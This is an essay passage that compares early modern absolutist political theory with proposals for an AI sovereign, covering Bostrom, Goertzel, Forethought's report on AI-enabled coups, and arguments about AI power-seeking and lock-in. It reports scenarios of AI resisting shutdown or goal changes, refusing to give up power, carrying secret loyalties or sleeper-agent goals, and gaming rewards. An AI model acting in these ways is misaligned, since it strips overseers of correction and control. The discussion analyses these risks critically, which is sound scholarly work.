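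Bostrom thinks a singleton could prevent arms races and other disasters that independent states cannot. He thinks one will probably form eventually, but does not say that people should create one. He also warns that no neighbouring state could invade a bad singleton or take in its refugees.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses "sovereign" for an AI with an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad, long-term goals. He distinguishes it from an oracle, which only answers questions, and a genie, which carries out one command and then waits for the next. In Bodin's political sense, an AI would be sovereign only if it ruled people and nobody could overrule it. An AI with an open-ended mandate to look after a forest would therefore be a sovereign in Bostrom's sense but not in Bodin's if a forestry ministry could overrule it.

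### One person in a million

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from some glass, a metal object and a battery. Nearly everyone would leave the ingredients alone, but a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy cities even if they suffered greatly for it.

His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at stopping individuals from causing it and at cooperating with one another. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

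Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residue. That would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. Moral education would not help much, because even halving their number would leave 4,000 and, he guesses, reduce the danger by only 5 or 10 per cent.

Hobbes also held that a few dangerous people are enough, because nobody can tell them from the rest. In the earlier example of two strangers, being caught off guard meant a loss of 10, and the threshold for striking first was one wicked person in eleven. If the loss is a million instead, one in a million is enough. A more destructive technology therefore strengthens Hobbes's argument even if people are no more wicked than before.

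Hobbes relied on punishment to keep dangerous people in order, but punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die. Bostrom's state has to catch such people before they act, which means watching everybody. In his "High-tech Panopticon", each person wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious behaviour, and human officers decide whether to question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, watching everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

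Bostrom's other reason is that states fail to coordinate, which is also close to Hobbes. Two countries might both prefer disarmament to an arms race, yet each might have strong reasons to strike first or cheat on a treaty. Hobbes thought sovereigns lived in a state of nature with one another, but he did not propose a ruler over them. He thought war between states was bearable because kings protected their own subjects' work while threatening their neighbours. A king cannot protect that work once a neighbour can destroy his cities in an afternoon, so Bostrom has a good reason to go further than Hobbes did.

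Bostrom's argument does not establish a need for absolute sovereignty. He says his hypothesis gives some reason to favour surveillance and global enforcement, but he deliberately does not judge whether the objections outweigh it. He also suggests requiring several independent bodies to give permission before the surveillance system operates. This is a small mixed government, and Hobbes would have expected its members to block one another. Bostrom leaves it to later work to determine whether such a system could be built well enough.

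The economist Samuel Hammond warns about the same small minority in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He compares AI to cheap glasses that let everyone see through walls. He notes that many shared places ban peanuts for everyone, though fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have a peanut allergy, and the rules for everyone might likewise depend on a few dangerous users of AI.

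Hammond draws the comparison with Hobbes. He argues that printing spread dissent faster than the institutions of seventeenth-century England could adapt, and that AI could do something similar to modern democracies. These democracies might end up under an "AI Leviathan" that watches everybody, or collapse and fragment. He hopes that defensive uses of AI will let people avoid both. He is also wary of panic, and recalls that after the attacks of September 2001, so many Americans drove instead of flying that perhaps 1,600 more of them died on the roads.

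### A nanny for two hundred years

Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, came closer to recommending a machine ruler. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he concluded with some reluctance that trying to build one was probably a good idea. His AI Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and it would control a worldwide surveillance network and a great many robots. It would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its work, help abolish disease and scarcity, and give up control within 200 years.

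Hobbes could have accepted most of Goertzel's case for an AI Nanny. Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technology, that it lets small groups do more and more damage with less skill and money, and that people are becoming less able to monitor it. He says he hates bosses but is no anarchist, because armed gangs would take over without governments. He thinks an AI Nanny is necessary in the same way, "due to the unsavory aspects of human nature".

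Another part of Goertzel's case is closer to Maistre's. When a critic asked how the Nanny would notice someone building a machine smarter than itself, Goertzel replied by picturing a friendly, intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. If people are like the chimpanzees, they are unfit to manage their own affairs even when they mean well, much as Maistre thought human reason was unfit to found a state. Maistre blamed this unfitness on sin, whereas Goertzel blames it on the speed and difficulty of the technology.

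Maistre would still have rejected Goertzel's Nanny. He thought it absurd for a few Frenchmen to write a constitution for "man" in general, and Goertzel's engineers would be writing one for the whole planet and strongly inhibiting the machine from changing the goals they gave it.

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. His Nanny would rule for a fixed term, but that term is longer than any king's life, and it must then hand over the world to a more intelligent AI rather than to the people it has been looking after. These conditions weaken the comparison with the Roman dictator, whom Bodin did not consider sovereign because his term was limited.

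He does give the Nanny a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance. This is a limit on paper, but the Nanny itself would judge what the majority would oppose, and it would control the robots. Bodin's king was in a similar position under natural law.

Kant objected that fatherly government treats adults as small children, and his objection applies even if the Nanny judges well. Goertzel might answer that being treated this way briefly is better than extinction, but nobody alive when the Nanny took over could expect to live to see its rule end.

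### Whoever gets there first

Goertzel says installing such a machine would require either more cooperation between the great powers than exists today, or one party acting "without asking everybody else's permission". He thinks both are conceivable and does not choose between them. Bostrom writes that his hypothesis would be satisfied if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose a scheme on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency.

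People who plan for the long-term governance of AI also use "AI Leviathan" in a narrower sense than Hammond's, to mean a single well-controlled AI, or an agency equipped with one, that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. They compare it with an international ban on advanced AI and with a race to develop defensive technology faster than weapons, often without settling on any of the three. States might set up the Leviathan by agreement, or the first developer to get far enough ahead might impose it. The second method resembles a suggestion the philosopher Bertrand Russell made in 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. He said the country could use its temporary advantage to force others to disarm, and he accepted that this might take one or two wars.

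These are Schmitt's reasons, although Goertzel and Bostrom do not appeal to him. Schmitt defines the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, and a first mover in AI would fit that definition rather well. No existing law authorises one company or country to govern the others, so the first mover's authority would come from the emergency and from its success in dealing with that emergency.

Schmitt's argument has the same weakness here as it had in Germany. The first mover would declare the emergency and would also gain the most from declaring it. Its rivals would probably call the declaration a pretext for conquest, and they might attack before the machine was ready, which could start the war the plan was meant to prevent.

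Bostrom also thinks the means of enforcement would have to exist before a dangerous discovery, because the world might have only hours or days to respond. If there is time to build them, there is also time to decide who may use them, for how long and with whose consent. His argument from surprise is therefore closer to Ackerman's emergency constitution than to Schmitt.

### Luther's subject under a machine

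Luther put belief beyond a prince's authority partly because no prince can see into people's hearts. In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagine a computer, the God Machine, that can. It monitors what everyone intends to do. If someone decides to commit murder, the machine changes the decision before he acts, and he never notices. It leaves petty lies and small acts of cheating alone.

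The God Machine is a thought experiment, not a plan, but its inventors defend it. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims justifies the restrictions. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes an earlier version of their argument. In that version, they argue that the law already forbids serious crimes, that the machine would merely make them impossible, and that the absence of victims outweighs any loss this involves.

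This is a strong argument about murder, because few people value the freedom to kill. But Luther's chain did not tame the savage animal, and *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* makes the related point that someone who has lost only the freedom to act may keep his immoral motives. The God Machine goes further than a chain because it acts on the decision itself, and so intervenes in the inner life, where Luther denied princes authority.

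Luther demanded that a subject ordered to hand over his New Testament refuse, but an AI sovereign might also make such disobedience impossible. A machine that prevented only atrocities would leave him free to keep the book, but a government that controlled the list of atrocities could add heresy to it. The machine would then change the heretic's mind, so nobody would need to punish him.

In *Better living through chemistry*, a reply to Savulescu and Persson, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the machine could make people unfree even if it never intervened. He draws on Philip Pettit's view that freedom means not being under someone else's power, so a slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree. This objection also applies to an absolute king, although a king cannot be present everywhere.

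*The ASI Leviathan*, a post on a Christian transhumanist blog, is the closest match to Luther. It declares that artificial superintelligence "must rule" so that human beings can flourish. It compares this ruler with Hobbes's, describes people as fallen bearers of God's image, and cites Romans 13 on the duty of government to restrain evil. The machine would punish aggression swiftly and prevent wars, but leave people free to worship, dissent and criticise every institution. The post adds that this Leviathan would be a steward and must not become a false god.

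Luther would have recognised the division between outward peace and inward faith. He would also have asked what a Christian should do when the steward oversteps, and the post gives no answer. It says that every system should be open to correction, without saying who could correct a superintelligence that declined. Its subjects would have freedom of conscience as long as the ruler kept granting it, whereas Luther's subject had a duty to act on his conscience when the ruler did not. (It is only one blog post, so it is no guide to how many Christians, or transhumanists, would agree with it.)

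### Does Leviathan describe rule by algorithm?

Recent scholars have compared Hobbes's state with the software that governments already use, mostly to criticise the software. *Erasing Agonism* (2026), an article in *Philosophy & Social Criticism*, argues that government by algorithm resembles Hobbes's scheme but goes further in suppressing disputes. Hobbes's text gives this some support, since he allows a condemned man to struggle and a subject to disbelieve in private. A system that predicts and prevents resistance leaves less room for either.

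Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, judged the use of AI in government by the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, John Rawls and Robert Nozick. They found too little accountability, participation, fairness and protection of rights, and too much coercion. They also found weaknesses in all five theories. They recommend combining parts of each, including what they call Hobbesian accountability, and strengthening democratic oversight.

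That is a surprising idea to take from Hobbes, whose sovereign answers to none of his subjects. But they owe him obedience only while he can protect them, so he has a task at which he can fail. An agency that uses a program to make decisions and then blames the program may not accept even that responsibility, which is the issue in Albania's Constitutional Court case.

The mathematician Alexander Gamburd uses the name Leviathan differently in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), where he worries about proofs that machines produce and other machines check. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a 166-page proof about the equations of fluid motion, and as far as Gamburd knew, no person had read it in full. He argues that the Enlightenment took mathematics as its example of knowledge that nobody has to accept on authority, and that this example is now in danger. Though Gamburd writes about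 mathematics and not government, subjects who could not follow their ruler's reasoning would have little choice but to accept it unexamined, as Maistre wanted people to accept the principles of government.

### Trusting people who do not exist yet

Some proposals for a powerful AI do not start from pessimism. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, described Coherent Extrapolated Volition. An AI would work out what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agreed. Goertzel considered Yudkowsky's ideas of this kind far too speculative and proposed the Nanny as an easier project.

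Yudkowsky is not exactly an optimist, since he does not trust people's present wishes. But he trusts what they would wish for if they knew more, which none of the four older writers would have done. Luther's wolves kill even when they have plenty of food, and knowing more might only make them better at killing. Schmitt would have doubted that enemies who knew all the facts would agree about anything important, and if they didn't, the machine would have little to act on.

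Yudkowsky's proposal might work if human wickedness comes mostly from ignorance and haste. If it comes from a corrupted will, the machine would have to correct people's wishes as well as inform them, and somebody would have to tell it what counts as a correction. Like Hobbes, though, Yudkowsky worried about conflict, and he hoped that people would have less reason to fight over such an AI because its builders could not write their own values into it.

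### Schmitt against the world state

Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, uses one of the absolutists to argue against a global sovereign. In a series of lectures on the Antichrist in 2025 and 2026, he warned that a tyrant could win power over the world by promising peace and safety. Such a ruler would talk constantly about nuclear war, climate change and dangerous AI until frightened people agreed to a single government that could stop all three.

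Thiel draws on Schmitt, who was hostile to the idea of a world state. In his later work, Schmitt wrote about the *katechon*, a mysterious restrainer who, in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, holds back the "man of lawlessness" until the end of time. Schmitt thought that Christian empires had once played this part, and Thiel thinks that whatever prevents a world government may be playing it now.

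Schmitt's theory can be used both to justify a first mover who seizes power in an emergency and to warn against the result. His sovereign rules one state among several and has enemies abroad. A sovereign over the whole world would have no foreign enemies, so it could find enemies only among its own subjects.

Thiel's warning is a useful reply to anyone who thinks safety is enough to justify unlimited power. It does not answer Bostrom, because a danger can be real even when it is also a convenient pretext. If people could make nuclear bombs in their kitchens, a world without common enforcement would not last long. Thiel accepts that both Armageddon and the Antichrist are dangers and says that people must find a way to avoid both, but he describes the dangers much more clearly than the way to avoid them. Palantir, meanwhile, sells governments software for searching through information about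 their citizens.

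## Would an AI ruler be exempt from the premise?

The tyrant in Thiel's lectures is human, and the best argument for an AI sovereign is that it would not be human. Kant thought any master would need a master too, but only because he had to look for masters among human beings, so a machine might be the just ruler he could not find.

A machine is not descended from Adam, so it would not inherit the corrupted will that Luther saw in princes. In Hobbes, people fight for gain, safety and reputation, and kings plunder their subjects to enrich favourites. A machine has no body to pamper, no children to put on the throne, no reason to fight over an insult, and no favourites unless somebody gives it some. Maistre hoped that an old, unmarried priest would escape most of the passions that disturb states, and a machine might escape them all. Its makers could also test it for years before giving it any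 power, which is hard to do with a crown prince.

An AI ruler could be free of the wickedness Luther complained about and still be dangerous. Its defender can say that the ruler is not bad, whereas Hobbes and Maistre had to argue that a bad man would do fairly little harm on the throne. But only Luther's version of the pessimistic premise is about badness. For Hobbes, frightened people are dangerous because of their situation, and for Schmitt, enemies are dangerous whether or not anyone is guilty. An AI could be dangerous in either of these ways.

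### Power without ambition

Hobbes wrote that even a man content with moderate power must keep seeking more, because he cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what he has. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012, argued something similar about machines. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) sets out their reasoning, which starts from the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. A machine that fetches coffee cannot fetch it after somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips. Materials, information and greater intelligence would help both machines. Bostrom calls such things convergent instrumental goals, and Tarsney points out that many of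 them, perhaps all, are forms of power.

Neither argument assumes that the power-seeker is wicked, or even likes power. The argument about machines also assumes less than Hobbes's, because his modest man seeks power only to protect himself from other people, while the paperclip machine would seek more metal even if it were alone on the planet. But Hobbes could point out that his readers bolted their doors, and the argument about machines has had much less evidence to support it.

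The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument conflates several claims. Power may help a machine achieve its goals, but it does not follow that the machine will pursue power, let alone cause a catastrophe to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Someone who expects machines to take over therefore has to show that the machines will care very little about what happens to people.

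Thorstad accepts that machines often end up with slightly wrong goals. One system, whose reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another had learned to open chests with keys, and in a place full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. But he thinks these systems were too simple to be much evidence about capable ones. He asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best language model, whether it would give everybody tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system can give the right answer and still act differently, just as a politician can when asked whether he would abuse his office. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise argues that, without strong further premises, a machine's general reason to stay on does not show that it would resist shutdown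 to a catastrophic degree.

These are good objections to the prediction that any capable machine will try to seize the world, but they are less reassuring about a machine that people have deliberately put in charge of it. Thorstad would have to rob the bank to get the money, whereas an AI sovereign would already hold power and would only have to refuse to give it up.

Tarsney's own results support the same conclusion. He models our ignorance of a machine's goals by treating its preferences among outcomes as random. Suppose there are ten possible futures, each equally likely to be the machine's favourite. If one choice keeps nine of them available and another leaves only the tenth, the machine has a nine in ten chance of doing better with the first. If each choice keeps five available, we can't use power to predict which one the machine will take. But if one choice lets the machine bring about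 any of the ten, it can't do better by refusing that choice, unless it cares how it got the power. Tarsney concludes that the general claim contains some truth but may not be very predictive, and that it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. He assumes that the machine consistently maximises something, which real systems may not do, and he is unsure how much weight the wider argument for catastrophe deserves.

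### Whose machine?

Even if engineers could build a machine that did not seek power and did just what it was told, someone would still have to give it orders. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use such machines to seize a state, including an established democracy.

The simplest way is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one leader. In one of the report's scenarios, a government hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a dispute with a rival power. The robots must follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict, so in some circumstances they would carry out an illegal order that helps him stage a coup.

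The loyalty might also be secret. The head of an AI company could replace his engineers with obedient AI and order it to make the next generation of systems loyal to him. Those systems would build the same loyalty into their successors, until an army bought some of them. Researchers have built small-scale "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they can act on them. A few people might also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into the army's robots. They might not need to control many robots, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions.

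All this is a forecast, and it depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design. Forethought also expects considerable pressure to make government systems obey the law. But with AI that never refuses orders, leaders would only need to be as ambitious as the people who already run companies and countries, not unusually wicked.

Hobbes's regress argument implies that if a company can retrain the machine or switch it off, the company is the real sovereign. The pessimistic premise then applies to its directors as much as to any king. If nobody can do either, the subjects have to trust the machine's own goals, which may give it a reason to keep power at the subjects' expense.

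A wicked founder would have strong reason to write his own interests into an AI ruler that nobody could correct later, though he could in principle build a just one, much as Hume's knaves may sometimes vote for a good law. Bodin remarked that rogues choose others like themselves, and this applies even more to people who can build the ruler they choose.

One way out is to let courts, a legislature and several rival companies each inspect the machine and stop it, so that no single group could use it against the rest. Forethought recommends safeguards of this kind: AI that refuses to help with coups, independent audits for secret loyalties, several suppliers of military systems, and a rule that nobody may direct enough of those systems to stage a coup. Most of these resemble the checks and balances that Madison defended. However, a machine that so many people could stop would not be an absolute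 sovereign.

### A ruler who needs nobody

Hobbes and Hume both noticed that a ruler's power rests on the opinions of the people who carry out his orders. In 2024, for example, South Korean soldiers obeyed their president half-heartedly. Robots would have only the opinions their makers gave them. Forethought argues that advanced AI could make strikes and civil disobedience useless, and that a new ruler could replace even the allies who put him in power. Most of the dictators in Svolik's figures lost power to insiders, but a ruler with a machine army might have no insiders who could remove him.

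The other old restraint is the ruler's interest in his subjects' work, which Olson thought would keep a settled bandit from taking everything. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) argues that this restraint would still hold for an AI ruler, even on pessimistic assumptions. He assumes a machine that is far stronger than any government, wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. In his example, the machine makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people own.

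If several such machines exist and people can move between them, each has a reason to take less so that its people don't leave. Thompson then considers a single machine with no rivals. In every period it can buy zinc, tax people or take everything they have. Buying is the least profitable option. Taking everything brings in the most at first, but people then have little reason to keep producing.

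Suppose that taking everything brings the machine 100 units of zinc this year and 5 in each later year, while a tax brings 40 every year. If it values next year's zinc at *d* times this year's, taxing is worth 40/(1 − *d*) in total and taking everything is worth 100 + 5*d*/(1 − *d*). Taxing is better when *d* is above 60/95, or about 0.63. If *d* is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and taking everything is worth 145.

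Thompson expects a superintelligent machine to be patient, because it can keep copies of itself and has no natural lifespan. He concludes that people face the worst outcome only if the machine is short-sighted and they can neither punish it nor leave. He therefore criticises proposals to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals. Such a machine might be less inclined to seek power, but if it had power anyway, it would behave like a roving bandit.

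He even considers a machine that expects to meet people only once. Those people could produce just enough to live on, leaving almost nothing to steal, and the machine would have to pay in advance for anything more.

An AI sovereign of the whole world would meet the first two conditions for the worst outcome by definition, since nobody could punish it and its subjects would have nowhere else to go. They would have to rely on its patience and on the assumption, behind the figure of 5, that the machine gets very little once people stop working. If it could run the mines with robots and produce 60 a year, taking everything would be worth 100 + 60*d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than the tax is worth however patient the machine is. With a *d* of 0.9, it would get 640 by taking everything, compared with 400 from the tax.

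Thompson replies that even if the machine mines better than people, its time may be worth more elsewhere, so it would leave the mining to them. This is comparative advantage, and the argument works well when the people will be there anyway. But people also use land, food and energy that the machine might use for something else. Horses could still do useful work when tractors arrived, but farmers stopped keeping most of them because their work was worth less than their feed.

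Thompson says little about a machine that needs nothing from people. He suggests that people might pay it to limit the harm it does, but it is hard to see what they could offer it.

Carvalho (2025), in an essay on the economic and political risks of AI, describes how the machine might lose its interest in human work. In his scenario, human-level AI concentrates the world economy, breaks democratic institutions and makes human productivity collapse. He thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. He presents this scenario as extreme and unlikely, and allows that AI might instead bring abundance and freedom. The precedent still counts against Thompson's argument, because settlers who wanted land rather than labour could be as patient as anyone without their patience helping the people who already lived there.

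Even where Thompson's model holds, it gives subjects little protection. He accepts that his ruler might be a "rational slave-owner" who provides food, healthcare and education because they raise output. That incentive gives subjects some protection against extermination and pointless cruelty, but none against tyranny, and it does not protect anyone too old or ill to be worth taxing.

### A mistake that lasts

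Human tyrants die, and their regimes eventually fall. Forethought warns that people who seized power with AI might rule indefinitely by leaving behind systems that kept pursuing their goals, which writers on AI often call lock-in. A machine that protected its goals from interference, as Omohundro and Bostrom expect, could produce lock-in without any human tyrant. Its makers would not have to be wicked either. If well-meaning Europeans had built a machine in 1700 to uphold the accepted morality of their time forever, it might still be protecting slavery.

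A permanent ruler is not worse on average just because it is permanent. Suppose half of all rulers are bad and each rules for 20 years. Over a thousand years, about half the years will be bad. If one ruler lasts the whole thousand years, either every year will be bad or none will, with equal probability, so the average is the same. Someone who mainly fears the worst outcome would still prefer the short reigns.

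On average, permanence does harm only if bad rulers would otherwise lose power sooner than good ones. If good and bad rulers were equally common, but bad ones lasted 5 years and good ones 20, only a fifth of the years would be bad. An AI sovereign would then do better only if its chance of being bad were below one in five. Death alone does not remove bad rulers sooner, because it takes good rulers as well, and Jones and Olken found that growth did not on average improve when an autocrat died. Elections and courts can remove bad rulers sooner if voters and judges are any good at recognising them.

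A strong reply from defenders of an AI sovereign is that the alternative might be irreversible too. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that many AI agents pursuing their own goals could by default create a free-for-all resembling the state of nature. If people did not survive the competition, they could not undo the result. The paper proposes an "AI Leviathan", in which AIs cooperate to restrain the selfish ones.

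The reply shows that permanence cannot settle the matter by itself, but it has the same gap as the original argument for a master. Even if dangerous machines need restraint, it does not follow that one machine must do all the restraining, or that nobody may restrain it. The paper's Leviathan is a group of AIs with differing objectives, so it looks more like the three officers than like Hobbes's sovereign. It could fail as they could, and the paper lists collusion, concentrated power and failure of the whole system among the risks.

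Thompson's model gives a more optimistic picture of competition, since people gain when machines have rivals. However, it assumes that the rivals compete for subjects without destroying one another's territory, whereas Hobbes would have expected them to go to war.

### Between the despot and the absent state

Some writers who take the danger of anarchy seriously still want a ruler with limits. Hammond looks for a middle way in a sequel to his first essay on AI and Leviathan, published on the Foundation for American Innovation's website. He restates Hobbes's case in economic terms, arguing that the more harm people can do one another, the more likely a country is to have either civil conflict or harsh enforcement.

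Hammond does not think that weakening the state makes people free. He compares Switzerland, whose 26 cantons largely govern themselves within a settled legal order, with Afghanistan, where a weak state left room for the Taliban to supply order instead. He also thinks that limiting the government is not enough, because private organisations would do much of the surveillance forbidden to the state. If AI made lie detectors almost perfect, for example, the American constitution would still let a defendant refuse the test, but an employer could secretly record staff and analyse their faces.

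In a third essay on the Foundation for American Innovation's website, Hammond calls his ideal "a constrained AI Leviathan", with a new balance between central and local power. He expects governments that adapt too slowly to break up or retreat to a few core tasks. To prevent this, he wants them to use AI, give up functions it makes obsolete and work out a new social contract. The first two measures might make a government more capable, but neither would let anyone stop it. The constraints would have to come from the social contract, the hardest part to design.

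Hammond takes his idea of balance from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for society to resist, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to protect anybody. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI to place countries by the strength of their state and society. Britain and the United States stay in the corridor as both grow stronger together. China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 leave it for despotism, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where Sánchez de la Sierra studied bandits, scores low on both measures. These results match Acemoglu and Robinson's own examples, but the match is not strong confirmation, because a language model may have learned from their book or from discussions of it.

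*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AI able to match or exceed people at every kind of decision could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Cheap automatic surveillance would let a state enforce every law all the time, including laws that work only because officials overlook small breaches. In 2022, for example, Tesla had to recall its self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. AI could also help private groups hide their money and activities, or organise so well that governments lose control.

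Hobbes thought that rival powers would always fight, and Madison thought that good design could prevent it. In Bullock and colleagues' account of the corridor, technology can create or destroy the balance between powers. They cite research suggesting that factory work helped democracy by making mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. If machines did the work, people would lose that source of strength, and a constitution that had worked for two centuries might stop working even if its text stayed the same.

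Bullock and his colleagues recommend keeping people in charge of important decisions, protecting privacy by technical means and finding new ways for citizens to take part in government. Their example of a trustworthy automatic system is Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on the social network X. Anyone can inspect its code, and it favours notes that people on different political sides find useful. These features are sensible for a website, but they do not show how people could restrain an AI ruler that controlled an army.

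In *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, a recorded talk, Sandberg explains why such protections may become more necessary. He describes institutions, from queues to markets, as tools that help people with limited minds coordinate, and until now these tools have depended on people acting for themselves. If AI can do both the coordinating and the work, producing wealth may no longer require human autonomy. People might then be rich without having any say in their own affairs, which Kant called despotism even under a kind ruler. Sandberg asks whether people can gain the better coordination and still keep a "liveable niche" of their own. If they can, it will probably be because they set up institutions to protect that niche while rulers still needed their work and obedience, since afterwards they would have little to bargain with.
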